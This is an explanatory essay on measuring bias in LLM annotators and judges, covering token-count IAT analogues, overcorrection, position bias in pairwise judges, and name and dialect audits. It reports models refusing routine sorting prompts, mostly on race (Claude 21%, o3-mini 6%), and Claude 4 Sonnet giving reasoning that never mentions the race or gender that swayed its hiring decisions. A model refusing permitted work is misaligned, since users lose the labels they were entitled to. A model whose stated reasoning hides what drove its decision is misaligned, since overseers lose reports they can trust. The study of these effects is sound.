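Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of tokens in those steps is roughly analogous to reaction time in the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting test on which Caliskan and colleagues modelled their own. Most people sort more slowly when, for example, they have to press the same key for Black faces and pleasant words.

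Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, gave three models a rule, such as always pairing men with careers and women with family, or the reverse. They then gave the model one name and asked for its category. Because the rule determines the answer, any effect of the stereotype has to appear in the number of tokens the model uses to reach it. Each model answered 12,920 prompts across ten such tests.

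In nine of the ten tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek R1 did so in eight, with smaller differences. In all six tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the association. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 covers five models, one of which showed the reverse pattern.

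Extra tokens are weak evidence of prejudice. All three models also used more tokens when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, or weapons with pleasant words. These pairings are unusual in text, so the instruction conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. *The First Impression Problem* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally write more when their reasoning conflicts with a first guess, across many kinds of task. That first guess may come from a stereotype, but separating the effect of a stereotype from that of rarity would require social and non-social pairings that are equally rare, and the ten tests don't match them for rarity.

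Claude's reversed result is just as hard to interpret. Its reasoning mentioned "IAT", the abbreviation of the psychological test, in 16% of the responses that Lee and Lai analysed, mostly when the instruction followed the stereotype. Those responses averaged 380 tokens, against 243 for the others. Claude used some of the extra tokens to discuss whether the request was harmful, so its score doesn't show that it had reversed or lost the association. It may also behave differently on an ordinary batch of tweets, which doesn't resemble a famous test.

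The refusals may matter more to someone labelling data. Claude refused 21% of the prompts and o3-mini refused 6%, and almost all of these refusals were in the tests about race. About 84% of Claude's refusals were to instructions that followed the stereotype, while about 85% of o3-mini's were to instructions that went against it. Each refusal is a missing label. If a model refuses more often on texts about one group, dropping those texts can create or hide a gap between groups, so refusals need to be counted by group.

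### Overcorrection

Training on ratings can push a model past equal treatment. Raters compare one pair of answers at a time, so they can't see when the model already treats groups equally on average. If they keep preferring the answer that is kinder to a group, the model keeps moving in that direction and can end up favouring the group it was trained not to disfavour, which is called *overcorrection*.

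From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the openly stated adjectives for African Americans became more favourable than those in any of the human surveys, while the adjectives linked to dialect stayed negative. Bai and colleagues found an average preference for gay people in both of their tests, but they didn't test the same models before post-training, so they can't show that post-training caused it. Törnberg's study of 19 models also found a reversal in hiring.

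A reversal in one decision does little to predict the next one. Claude 3 Sonnet strongly favoured gay people in the word association test, with a score of −0.64, yet disfavoured them 67% of the time in the main decision test. With two other sets of decision prompts, it disfavoured them 44% and 43% of the time, so the direction of the bias depended on the wording.

A tester who checks only the overcorrected decision can wrongly conclude that the old bias is gone or that the model now favours the group everywhere. Bai and colleagues' experiment with yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time illustrates the first mistake. They scored GPT-4's answers from 0 (never agreeing to an assignment) to 1 (always agreeing). For favourable roles, the score was 0.97 for members of marginalised groups and 0.93 for others. For unfavourable roles, the scores were 0.85 and 0.59. The prompts began with the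 word-sorting task, which may have widened the difference. Still, a tester who asked only about favourable roles would have found a slight advantage for marginalised groups and missed that GPT-4 agreed to unfavourable roles much more often for them than for others.

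## Testing for bias toward the order of options

An LLM judge can return a different verdict on the same two answers when someone swaps their order. This bias is easier to detect than a social bias, because the test needs no human ratings. Swapping the answers can't change which one is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong.

### Why order affects the answer

Order bias comes partly from the design of the models. An LLM processes its prompt in layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates the representation of every token by mixing in those of other tokens. In most LLMs, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this gives early tokens an advantage that grows with the number of layers.

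If each token in a three-token text gives equal weight to itself and every token before it, a third of the last token's representation comes from the first token after one layer. In the second layer, the last token averages three representations that contain the first token in shares of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the first token's share rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%. After a third layer, it is 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text's content.

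Most models also encode positions in a way that gives nearby tokens more weight within each layer, which works in the other direction. For one simple version of this decay, the influence of a token *x* places back after *t* layers is roughly proportional to

[(t + x)! / (t! x!)] × e^(−mx)

where *m* is the strength of the decay. The influence peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With t = 10 and m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves the peak to 190 tokens back, and doubling the decay instead moves it to about 45. So the design alone can favour early or late text, depending on these settings.

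Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up a label in a list. The familiar pattern, in which models use the middle of a text least, appeared only when the training examples had put the answer at the beginning or the end. Their theory also leaves out *residual connections*, which carry each token's existing representation forward alongside the new mixture. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include these connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and find that influence does not have to collapse onto the first token. With a realistic number of layers, it is often U-shaped, highest at both ends.

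Both theories describe how much each part of the prompt influences the output. The judge could still reject the answer with more influence because its mistakes count for more, so I wouldn't use either theory to predict the direction of a particular judge's bias.

A second cause is a learned preference for certain answer labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models favoured the option labelled "A" even when it was not first in the list. A test that always labels the first option "A" can't separate this preference from a preference for the first position, so a tester has to vary the letters and positions independently.

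Order also matters more when the options are close in quality. If a judge gives the first option a fixed bonus, that bonus can change the result only when the quality gap is smaller than the bonus. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* cites a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that the quality gap between two answers significantly affected position bias. Similarity of wording is a poor guide to which options are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the pairs on which judges flipped had an average similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the other pairs.

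### The two-order test

In the basic test, the tester shows the judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and records which answer wins each time. Suppose a developer compares two chatbots, A and B, on 200 questions, and the judge picks A's answer in both orders on 90 questions and B's in both orders on 50. On another 45 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on the remaining 15 whichever comes second.

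| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap-flip rate | (45 + 15) / 200 | 30% |
| A's win rate when shown first | (90 + 45) / 200 | 67.5% |
| A's win rate when shown second | (90 + 15) / 200 | 52.5% |
| A's average win rate | (67.5% + 52.5%) / 2 | 60% |
| A's win rate without flipped pairs | 90 / (90 + 50) | 64% |

The flip rate should be reported with the direction of the flips. Here 45 of the 60 flips went to the first answer, which would be very unlikely if the judge had no preference for a slot. The 15-point difference between A's two win rates measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of flip. If 30 flips had gone each way, A would have won 60% of the time in either slot and the difference would be zero, but the judge's choice would still have changed with the order on 30% of the questions.

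The 60% average is the best single figure for comparing the two chatbots because it uses all 200 questions, counting each flipped pair as half a win for each side. The 64% figure measures how often A wins on the 140 questions where the judge gives a consistent verdict. The answers to those questions probably differ more clearly, so they aren't a random sample of the 200. A developer who reports 64% should also report next to it that 30% of the pairs were dropped.

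We can't tell from either figure how people would judge the flipped pairs. If people agreed with the judge on all the other pairs, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 45%, if they preferred B on all 60 flipped pairs, to 75%, if they preferred A on all 60. It is therefore clearest to report the 60% average along with the full split: 45% consistently for A, 25% consistently for B, 22.5% for the first slot and 7.5% for the second.

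The margin of error should also be calculated with the question as the unit, because the two verdicts on each question are related. Scoring each question 1, 0.5 or 0 for A gives a 95% margin of about 5.6 points. Treating the 400 verdicts as independent gives 4.8 points, which is too narrow.

Some flips are noise. The tester can estimate how many by repeating some comparisons in the same order and measuring how often the verdict changes, then report that rate with the flip rate. The study of summaries did this for 50 of its articles. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts on repeated calls but flipped on 45% to 47% of pairs when the order changed, so nearly all of its flips came from order. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% of its verdicts on repeated calls and flipped on 21% to 26% of pairs, so noise could account for more than half of its flips.

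### Flip rates in recent judges

When Zheng and colleagues popularised LLM judges in 2023, they also reported position bias and recommended judging each pair in both orders. Early studies mostly found a preference for the first answer, but more recent results include preferences for the second as well.

In the November 2026 study of summaries, four judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, all cut to a similar length. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after them.

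| Judge | Article placed | Flip rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53% | 52% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 33% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 46% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 49% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 24% | 11% | 12% |

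(Rounding accounts for small differences between the columns.)

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article was enough to change DeepSeek-V3.1's very strong preference for the first slot into a clear preference for the second. A flip rate therefore applies only to a particular judge and prompt layout, and a tester who changes the layout has to measure it again.

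In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on another set of summaries in October 2026, this time allowing ties. All three favored the second summary, but by very different amounts. When each pair was shown in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs and whichever came first both times on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to the fitted order effects, if two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, the second would win about 99% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 55% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

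Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively free of position bias because the plausible range for its order effect includes zero. That description may be slightly too favorable, since a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur only about once in 200 tries if the pairs were independent and the judge favored neither position.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these datasets, with over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks with human preferences. The judges saw the options in both orders, and the order effects differed in size and direction from judge to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again among the five least consistent judges on the largest benchmark, which makes it less likely that its result above was due to one particular prompt.

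None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to those models. The numbers are still good evidence that the bias is common and that its direction can't be guessed.

### Survey options, rubric scores and criteria

The same test works for any list in a prompt, such as the details in a simulated respondent's profile or a pair of job candidates. A single swap is not enough when there are more than two options.

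Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then repeated each question with its answers in different orders and averaged the probabilities for each answer. They used every possible order for most questions, but capped the number of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models.

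Before this adjustment, the models' answers seemed to differ. Afterwards, models without post-training gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options, whatever the question. For example, a hypothetical model might give "A" a probability of 80% regardless of what "A" stands for. Its estimate would then be 80% male when "male" is listed first and 80% female when "female" is listed first, which averages to 50% for each. Shuffling removes the bias, but the resulting 50% contains no information about the population.

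Models with post-training varied more between questions, but most were no closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest, was nearer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions. This also affects claims about whom a model represents, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look most similar to whichever group is evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in several opinion surveys as well.

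These models are old, and the main experiment didn't ask them to answer as a described person. The result is a reason to shuffle the options in a new survey simulation, but it is weak evidence about how a current model with a detailed persona prompt would answer. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used a version of the test that needs less compute, reversing the options and mapping the answers back to the original order. They also scrambled letters inside words, which is a useful control because a model whose answers change as much after a few typos as after reversing the options may be unstable in general.

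A *rubric* is a list of scores with a description of each, such as "1: incoherent" to "5: very well organised". A judge using a rubric scores one answer at a time, so there are no answers to swap, but it still picks a score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six judges with ten orders of a five-point rubric: five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five rotations of the reverse. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time, even if most answers deserved a 4.

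On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, picking the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. For most judges, the bias was smallest with three or five possible scores and larger with two or nine, so switching to a yes-or-no scale is not a reliable way to avoid it.

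When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. If the prompt asks about coherence, then relevance, then fluency, the fluency score may depend on fluency being last. In the same study, position affected the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the scores within the rubric would not remove this effect, so a careful test also shuffles the criteria.

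These shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four answers to the same prompt in two ways, by averaging over ten rubric orders and by running the standard order ten times. The two methods produced different winners on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may come from ties, since ten nearly identical runs on a five-point scale often leave two answers with the same score.

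### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, and this should be the default. It doubles the number of judgments but stops either answer from gaining an overall advantage from its position. It does not correct biases toward features of the answers themselves, such as length. In the study of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the time before length was controlled for. A judge that always picked the longer summary would have a flip rate of zero, because it would choose the same summary in both orders.

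Longer lists can be shown in *balanced permutations*, in which every option appears equally often in every position, or in random orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found little difference between the two. With both methods, the first few orders gave most of the benefit. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders did, and five gave 87%. Running the standard order ten times gave 8%. Balanced orders clearly beat the standard order in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the more biased judges.

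Telling the judge to ignore the order is cheaper, but in that study it reduced the bias by only about 1%. Adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced it by about a third.

Offering an "equal" option for close calls has mixed results. In the study of summaries, it reduced outright flips in seven of eight settings, but it also created a new kind of inconsistency, in which the judge chooses "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27% to 13%, while another 26% of pairs became inconsistent in the new way. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "equal", yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the option was available.

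The option to answer "equal" worked better when the judge scored each criterion separately and first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own. Adding both the option and the analysis cut total inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with scoring by criterion alone. Much of this reduction came from ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders 51% to 67% of the time and named a consistent winner only 9% to 29% of the time. Studies also need to report the share of consistent winners, because a judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the ties were right.

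The last remedy estimates the order effect and removes it statistically. The *Bradley-Terry model* uses the same formula as the reward model in post-training, with a score for each answer or chatbot. Cai and colleagues add a term for order:

log [P / (1 − P)] = s_A − s_B + a × b

P is the probability that the judge prefers A, and s_A and s_B are the scores. The value of *a* is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and *b* is the judge's order effect, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot.

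In the 200-question example, the left side of the equation is 0.73 when A comes first and 0.10 when A comes second. Half the sum of these values gives a score difference of 0.42, and half the gap between them gives an order effect of 0.32. Without the order effect, A would win 60.2% of the time, almost the same as the 60% average.

The two methods give clearly different estimates when the bias is strong. If the score difference is 1 and the order effect is 3, A wins 98% of the time when it is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, but the model's estimate without the order effect is 73%. Averaging cancels the advantage of the slot but pulls the result towards 50%, which can make a strongly biased judge appear to have little preference between two chatbots. However, the 73% depends on the assumption that order adds the same amount to every comparison, and the results for different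 prompt layouts suggest that this may not hold.

An order term is most useful when the data are already collected and the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues took the five least consistent judges and kept all their judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the swapped order. Methods without an order term became clearly worse at predicting human preferences, while methods with one stayed stable.

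The order term can't be separated from the difference in scores if chatbot A always came first and B was its only opponent, because the data then determine only the sum of the two. With three chatbots, the order effect can sometimes be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Each pair gives an equation containing the difference in scores plus the order effect, b, and adding the three equations cancels the scores and leaves 3b. If the judge never compared A with C, different scores could account for any order effect, and the developer has to collect more comparisons, either between A and C or of an existing pair in the other order.

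## Testing whether names and dialect change the labels

Much like the two-order test, a test for social bias involves changing something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the name in a text, and counting how often the label changes. The design comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers made-up résumés with different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put 14 language models in the employer's place.

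### The matched-pair procedure

The tester first chooses a cue that signals a person's group. Names are the easiest to swap, but they convey more than race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what 30 names from such tests suggested to them. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time, but they read the Black-coded names as lower-status in 56% of ratings and the white-coded names in none. They took people with the Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. If a model gives Tamika a worse label than Emily, the cause could be race, presumed class or both. This matters for explaining the bias, though perhaps less for deciding whether to use the model, because real people named Tamika would get the worse label whatever the cause.

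Different cues to the same group can also give different results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue shifted the answers. The shifts from names and from stated race correlated at about 0.84, but those from dialect correlated with the others at only about 0.49. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and stated race often produced one. A tester who finds no gap with names therefore still has to test dialect.

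The two texts must differ only in the name or dialect. This is easy with names but hard with dialect. Changing "he be working" to "he is working", for example, loses the habitual meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a useful check, in which a Gemini model translated 17,479 real tweets from AAVE into SAE and back. If an annotator gives the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation probably kept whatever the label depends on. Three native speakers also checked 2,000 of the tweets and their translations.

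A test with only one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name, however many texts it uses. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender, and gave men and women of the same racial group the same surnames. The texts should also vary and resemble the ones the model will label.

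The analysis should then compare the two labels within each pair. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications and asked for a yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these it chose only the white-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different answers:

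χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With b = 953 and c = 443, this gives 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The four pairs from each job posting aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the margins of error with the posting as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

Some differences within pairs are noise. In one model that Morla and colleagues tested, the score changed on about two thirds of repeated identical prompts. A tester can measure this noise by repeating prompts, but has to compare differences taken over the same number of scores. If six groups' scores are random draws from the same normal distribution, the highest and lowest will differ by 2.25 times as much, on average, as two draws do. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* divided a six-group spread by a two-run difference and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial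 bias, although almost all of it was an artefact of comparing six scores with two.

Testing many labels also makes false positives more likely. A study with 2,964 tests and no bias would still produce about 148 results significant at the 5% level. The strict *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A milder correction controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

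The last step is to collect human labels on the same pairs, which most studies skip. It allows a tester to calculate how much prejudice the model adds:

added gap = (model's AAVE average − model's SAE average) − (raters' AAVE average − raters' SAE average)

Each rater should see only one version of a text. In the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, drawing workers' attention to dialect lowered their ratings of how offensive AAVE tweets could be. Raters who see both versions may therefore guess the test's purpose and adjust their answers.

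### Small gaps for names, large gaps for dialect

Törnberg applied most of this procedure to annotation between January and March 2026, with 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The names experiment used 200 first names, 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Törnberg inserted them into 211 short introductions. Each introduction gave the person's name and a short self-description, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each model answered yes or no to 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. Together, the models gave about 4 million answers.

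Most of the gaps were a few points or less. Compared with white names, Black names lowered the share of "yes" answers for "self-disciplined" by 6.0 points and raised it for "aggressive" by 1.2. Asian names raised "intelligent" by 4.3 points but lowered "confident" by 3.6 and "leader" by 3.2. Hispanic names raised "intelligent" by 3.6 points and "poor" by 2.2. Not every gap fitted a stereotype, since 18 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less angry.

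After correction for the false discovery rate, 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, label and group were significant. The most common significant result favoured a minority, with 12 of the 19 models labelling people with Arab names as more hireable. The average gap across all 19 models was 7.6 points.

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages in SAE and made an AAVE version of each by adding features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives. The models answered 14 of the earlier questions for each introduction and rated each message for toxicity and anger. The difference between dialects was significant in 121 of the 304 combinations of model and label. The table compares the results of the two experiments in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

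| Label | Black names minus white names | AAVE minus SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Angry message | not tested | +15.3 |
| Toxic message | not tested | +9.1 |

The gap for professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across the models. Llama 4 Maverick called the tone professional in 94% of its answers about SAE introductions and in none about the AAVE versions. In 22% of its answers about the AAVE versions, it guessed that the writer had been in prison, but it never did so for the SAE versions.

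The effect on hireability reverses between the two columns, with all 19 models favouring Black names but penalising AAVE. An audit that tested only names would have missed the much larger dialect penalty. Törnberg suggests that post-training overcorrected for names because auditors can easily spot a name-based hiring gap, while few look for one based on dialect.

### How well the results hold up

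The evidence on names is fairly weak for any single model. Each model received 3,000 pairs per label, roughly 750 for each of four minority groups. If the name changed the label in 10% of a group's pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 points, wider than many of the reported gaps. Most of the 2,848 non-significant results are therefore inconclusive, and a study as large as the one by Gao and colleagues might have found many more small biases.

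Törnberg relies a good deal on agreement among the models instead. For example, 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. If each model were independent and equally likely to lean either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 13,000 tries. But the models aren't independent, because they learned from overlapping text and, like the nine pooled judges described earlier, may make the same mistakes. All 19 also saw the same names and introductions, so any oddity in the materials could push them all in the same direction. The Black female names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older woman, and the Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh.

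Tonneau and colleagues used three lists with few names in common, and the shifts they produced correlated at about 0.99. Törnberg could reply that the choice of names therefore matters little, but the shifts from Black names and from white names also correlated at about 0.99, so the agreement between lists may mostly reflect the effect of mentioning any name at all. A better reply is that agreement between models is useful to annotators even if it isn't independent evidence, because it means that switching to another model probably won't remove the gap.

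The dialect gaps are too large to be chance. Törnberg's main test treats each pair of texts as one observation, so the 50 repeats don't inflate the sample, and 15 pairs are enough to detect a 77-point gap. The bigger worry is that Törnberg wrote the pairs by applying a list of dialect features, and the paper mentions no check by AAVE speakers. Real writers may use fewer of these features at once. All 20 messages rated for toxicity expressed confrontation or frustration, so the 9.1-point gap may not carry over to ordinary tweets. Each prompt also mixed texts in both dialects, and the contrast may have widened the gaps.

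*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives some support to Törnberg's view of the invented texts, citing earlier findings that artificial AAVE tends to understate the effects of the real dialect. In its own test, six open models labelled the real tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets for which a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, 13% to 48% got a different label in SAE, depending on the model. This strongly supports the claim that dialect affects labels. But the measure counts changes in any direction, so it doesn't show that the models labelled AAVE tweets more negatively.

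It is also unclear how much of the largest gap is prejudice. In everyday use, "professional tone" often means standard workplace English, and many human raters would probably apply it that way. A model that did the same would be predicting those raters correctly. Törnberg answers that AAVE is fully rule-governed, so the penalty has no linguistic basis, and that the ordinary meaning of "professional" is part of the problem. Both points seem right, but they concern what the label ought to mean. The hireability gap is harder to explain without prejudice, since the introductions contained the same facts about the person in both dialects. Even there, a comparison with informal SAE or another nonstandard dialect would help separate a reaction to AAVE from a reaction to informal writing. Hofmann and colleagues ran controls of this kind, but Törnberg did not.

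The study's most important gap is that no people labelled the same pairs, so it can't show whether the models reproduce human prejudice or add to it. If human raters called the AAVE messages toxic 15 points more often, the models would be less prejudiced than the people they replace.

Older evidence suggests human labels contain some of this prejudice. Sap and colleagues measured how strongly the wording of tweets in two widely used labelled collections suggested AAVE. This measure had a correlation of 0.42 with crowd workers' "offensive" labels in one collection and 0.35 with their "abusive" labels in the other. They also found that, among tweets by people who had reported their race, a classifier trained on the first collection was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if the author was African American. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson,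 Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar pattern in the same year as Sap and colleagues, in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

These comparisons used different tweets for each group, so they assume, as Sap and colleagues state, that the average tweet isn't inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. A few comparisons of matched phrases don't need this assumption. Perspective, a toxicity detector owned by Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAVE speakers understand the second phrase as non-toxic. Perspective was trained on crowd workers' labels, and a later study by Sap and colleagues found that its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. These results don't show how raters would label Törnberg's 35 pairs.

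Törnberg can fairly reply that some uses, such as deleting toxic posts, don't require this comparison. Törnberg is also right that the usual validation, comparing a small sample of labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal the bias. This is especially true if the human labels are biased too, because the model can then score well by repeating the raters' mistakes. But anyone who wants to predict human judgments could collect the missing ratings with little effort. Twenty ratings of each version of the 35 pairs would come to 1,400 short judgments.

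### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Gaps also depend on what else is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers with the names changed. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white names was under 2 points in all four open models tested. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and culture description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates.

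Gaps of 6 to 9 points between groups of candidates appeared in the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description.

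Removing names did not remove the bias. In another experiment, anonymous résumés listed membership of an alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In Claude 4 Sonnet, the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

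What did work was changing the model's internal states. Karvonen and Marks averaged these states over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates the two. They then moved each state, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if v·u is 5 and the midpoint is 3, the formula subtracts 2 units of u. Doing the same for gender kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested. The method also removed most of the gap between colleges, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college rather than just reacting to its prestige. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of most commercial models can't use it.

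Later studies partly agree on the direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched automatically for biases and found similar ones, but it used the same résumés, so it is not a fully independent replication. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence. Among 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. The researchers see a reversal between generations of models, but one model is weak evidence about the older generation.

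Other audits suggest the opposite. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one with over 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models and stated each candidate's race outright. Non-white candidates' scores fell when the job posting used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in place of inclusive wording. They also describe a 2025 audit of over 360,000 résumés, in which models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. A test that compared names only by race would find no gap if these two differences were equally large.

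Human employers provide a rough standard for the hiring results. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, Kline, Rose and Walters found that employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by a similar 2.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0. The employers and models judged different applications, but a researcher who used Llama-3.1-8B to predict callbacks at these companies would probably get the direction of the gap wrong.

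## Testing for bias by gender, religion, age, nationality and politics

The same model can favour women in one task and men in another. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with users who stated their sex. When the users answered multiple-choice questions and the models marked the answers right or wrong, every significant difference favoured women, whose answers were marked right more often than men's, including wrong answers. When the users asked what salary to request at a job interview, the models tended to suggest lower figures to women.

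### Harsher judgments of men

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) tested how nine models judge fairness, using 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". Each sentence was written in 27 versions, changing the pronoun or adding a phrase like "as a woman", and the models classified every version as fair or unfair. All nine called the claim fair more often for women than for men, by 2.4 to 14.0 percentage points, and most called it fair more often still for non-binary people. Half of the original claims were unfair, so this tendency led to errors. Five of the models were 4 to 9 points less accurate on claims by non-binary people than on claims by women.

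Grammatical person affected the verdicts about as much as gender did. In Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine models, changing a claim from the first person to the second lowered the share of "fair" verdicts by 7 points, while changing a woman to a man lowered it by 9. A test that compares "she" with "he" therefore has to keep the grammatical person the same.

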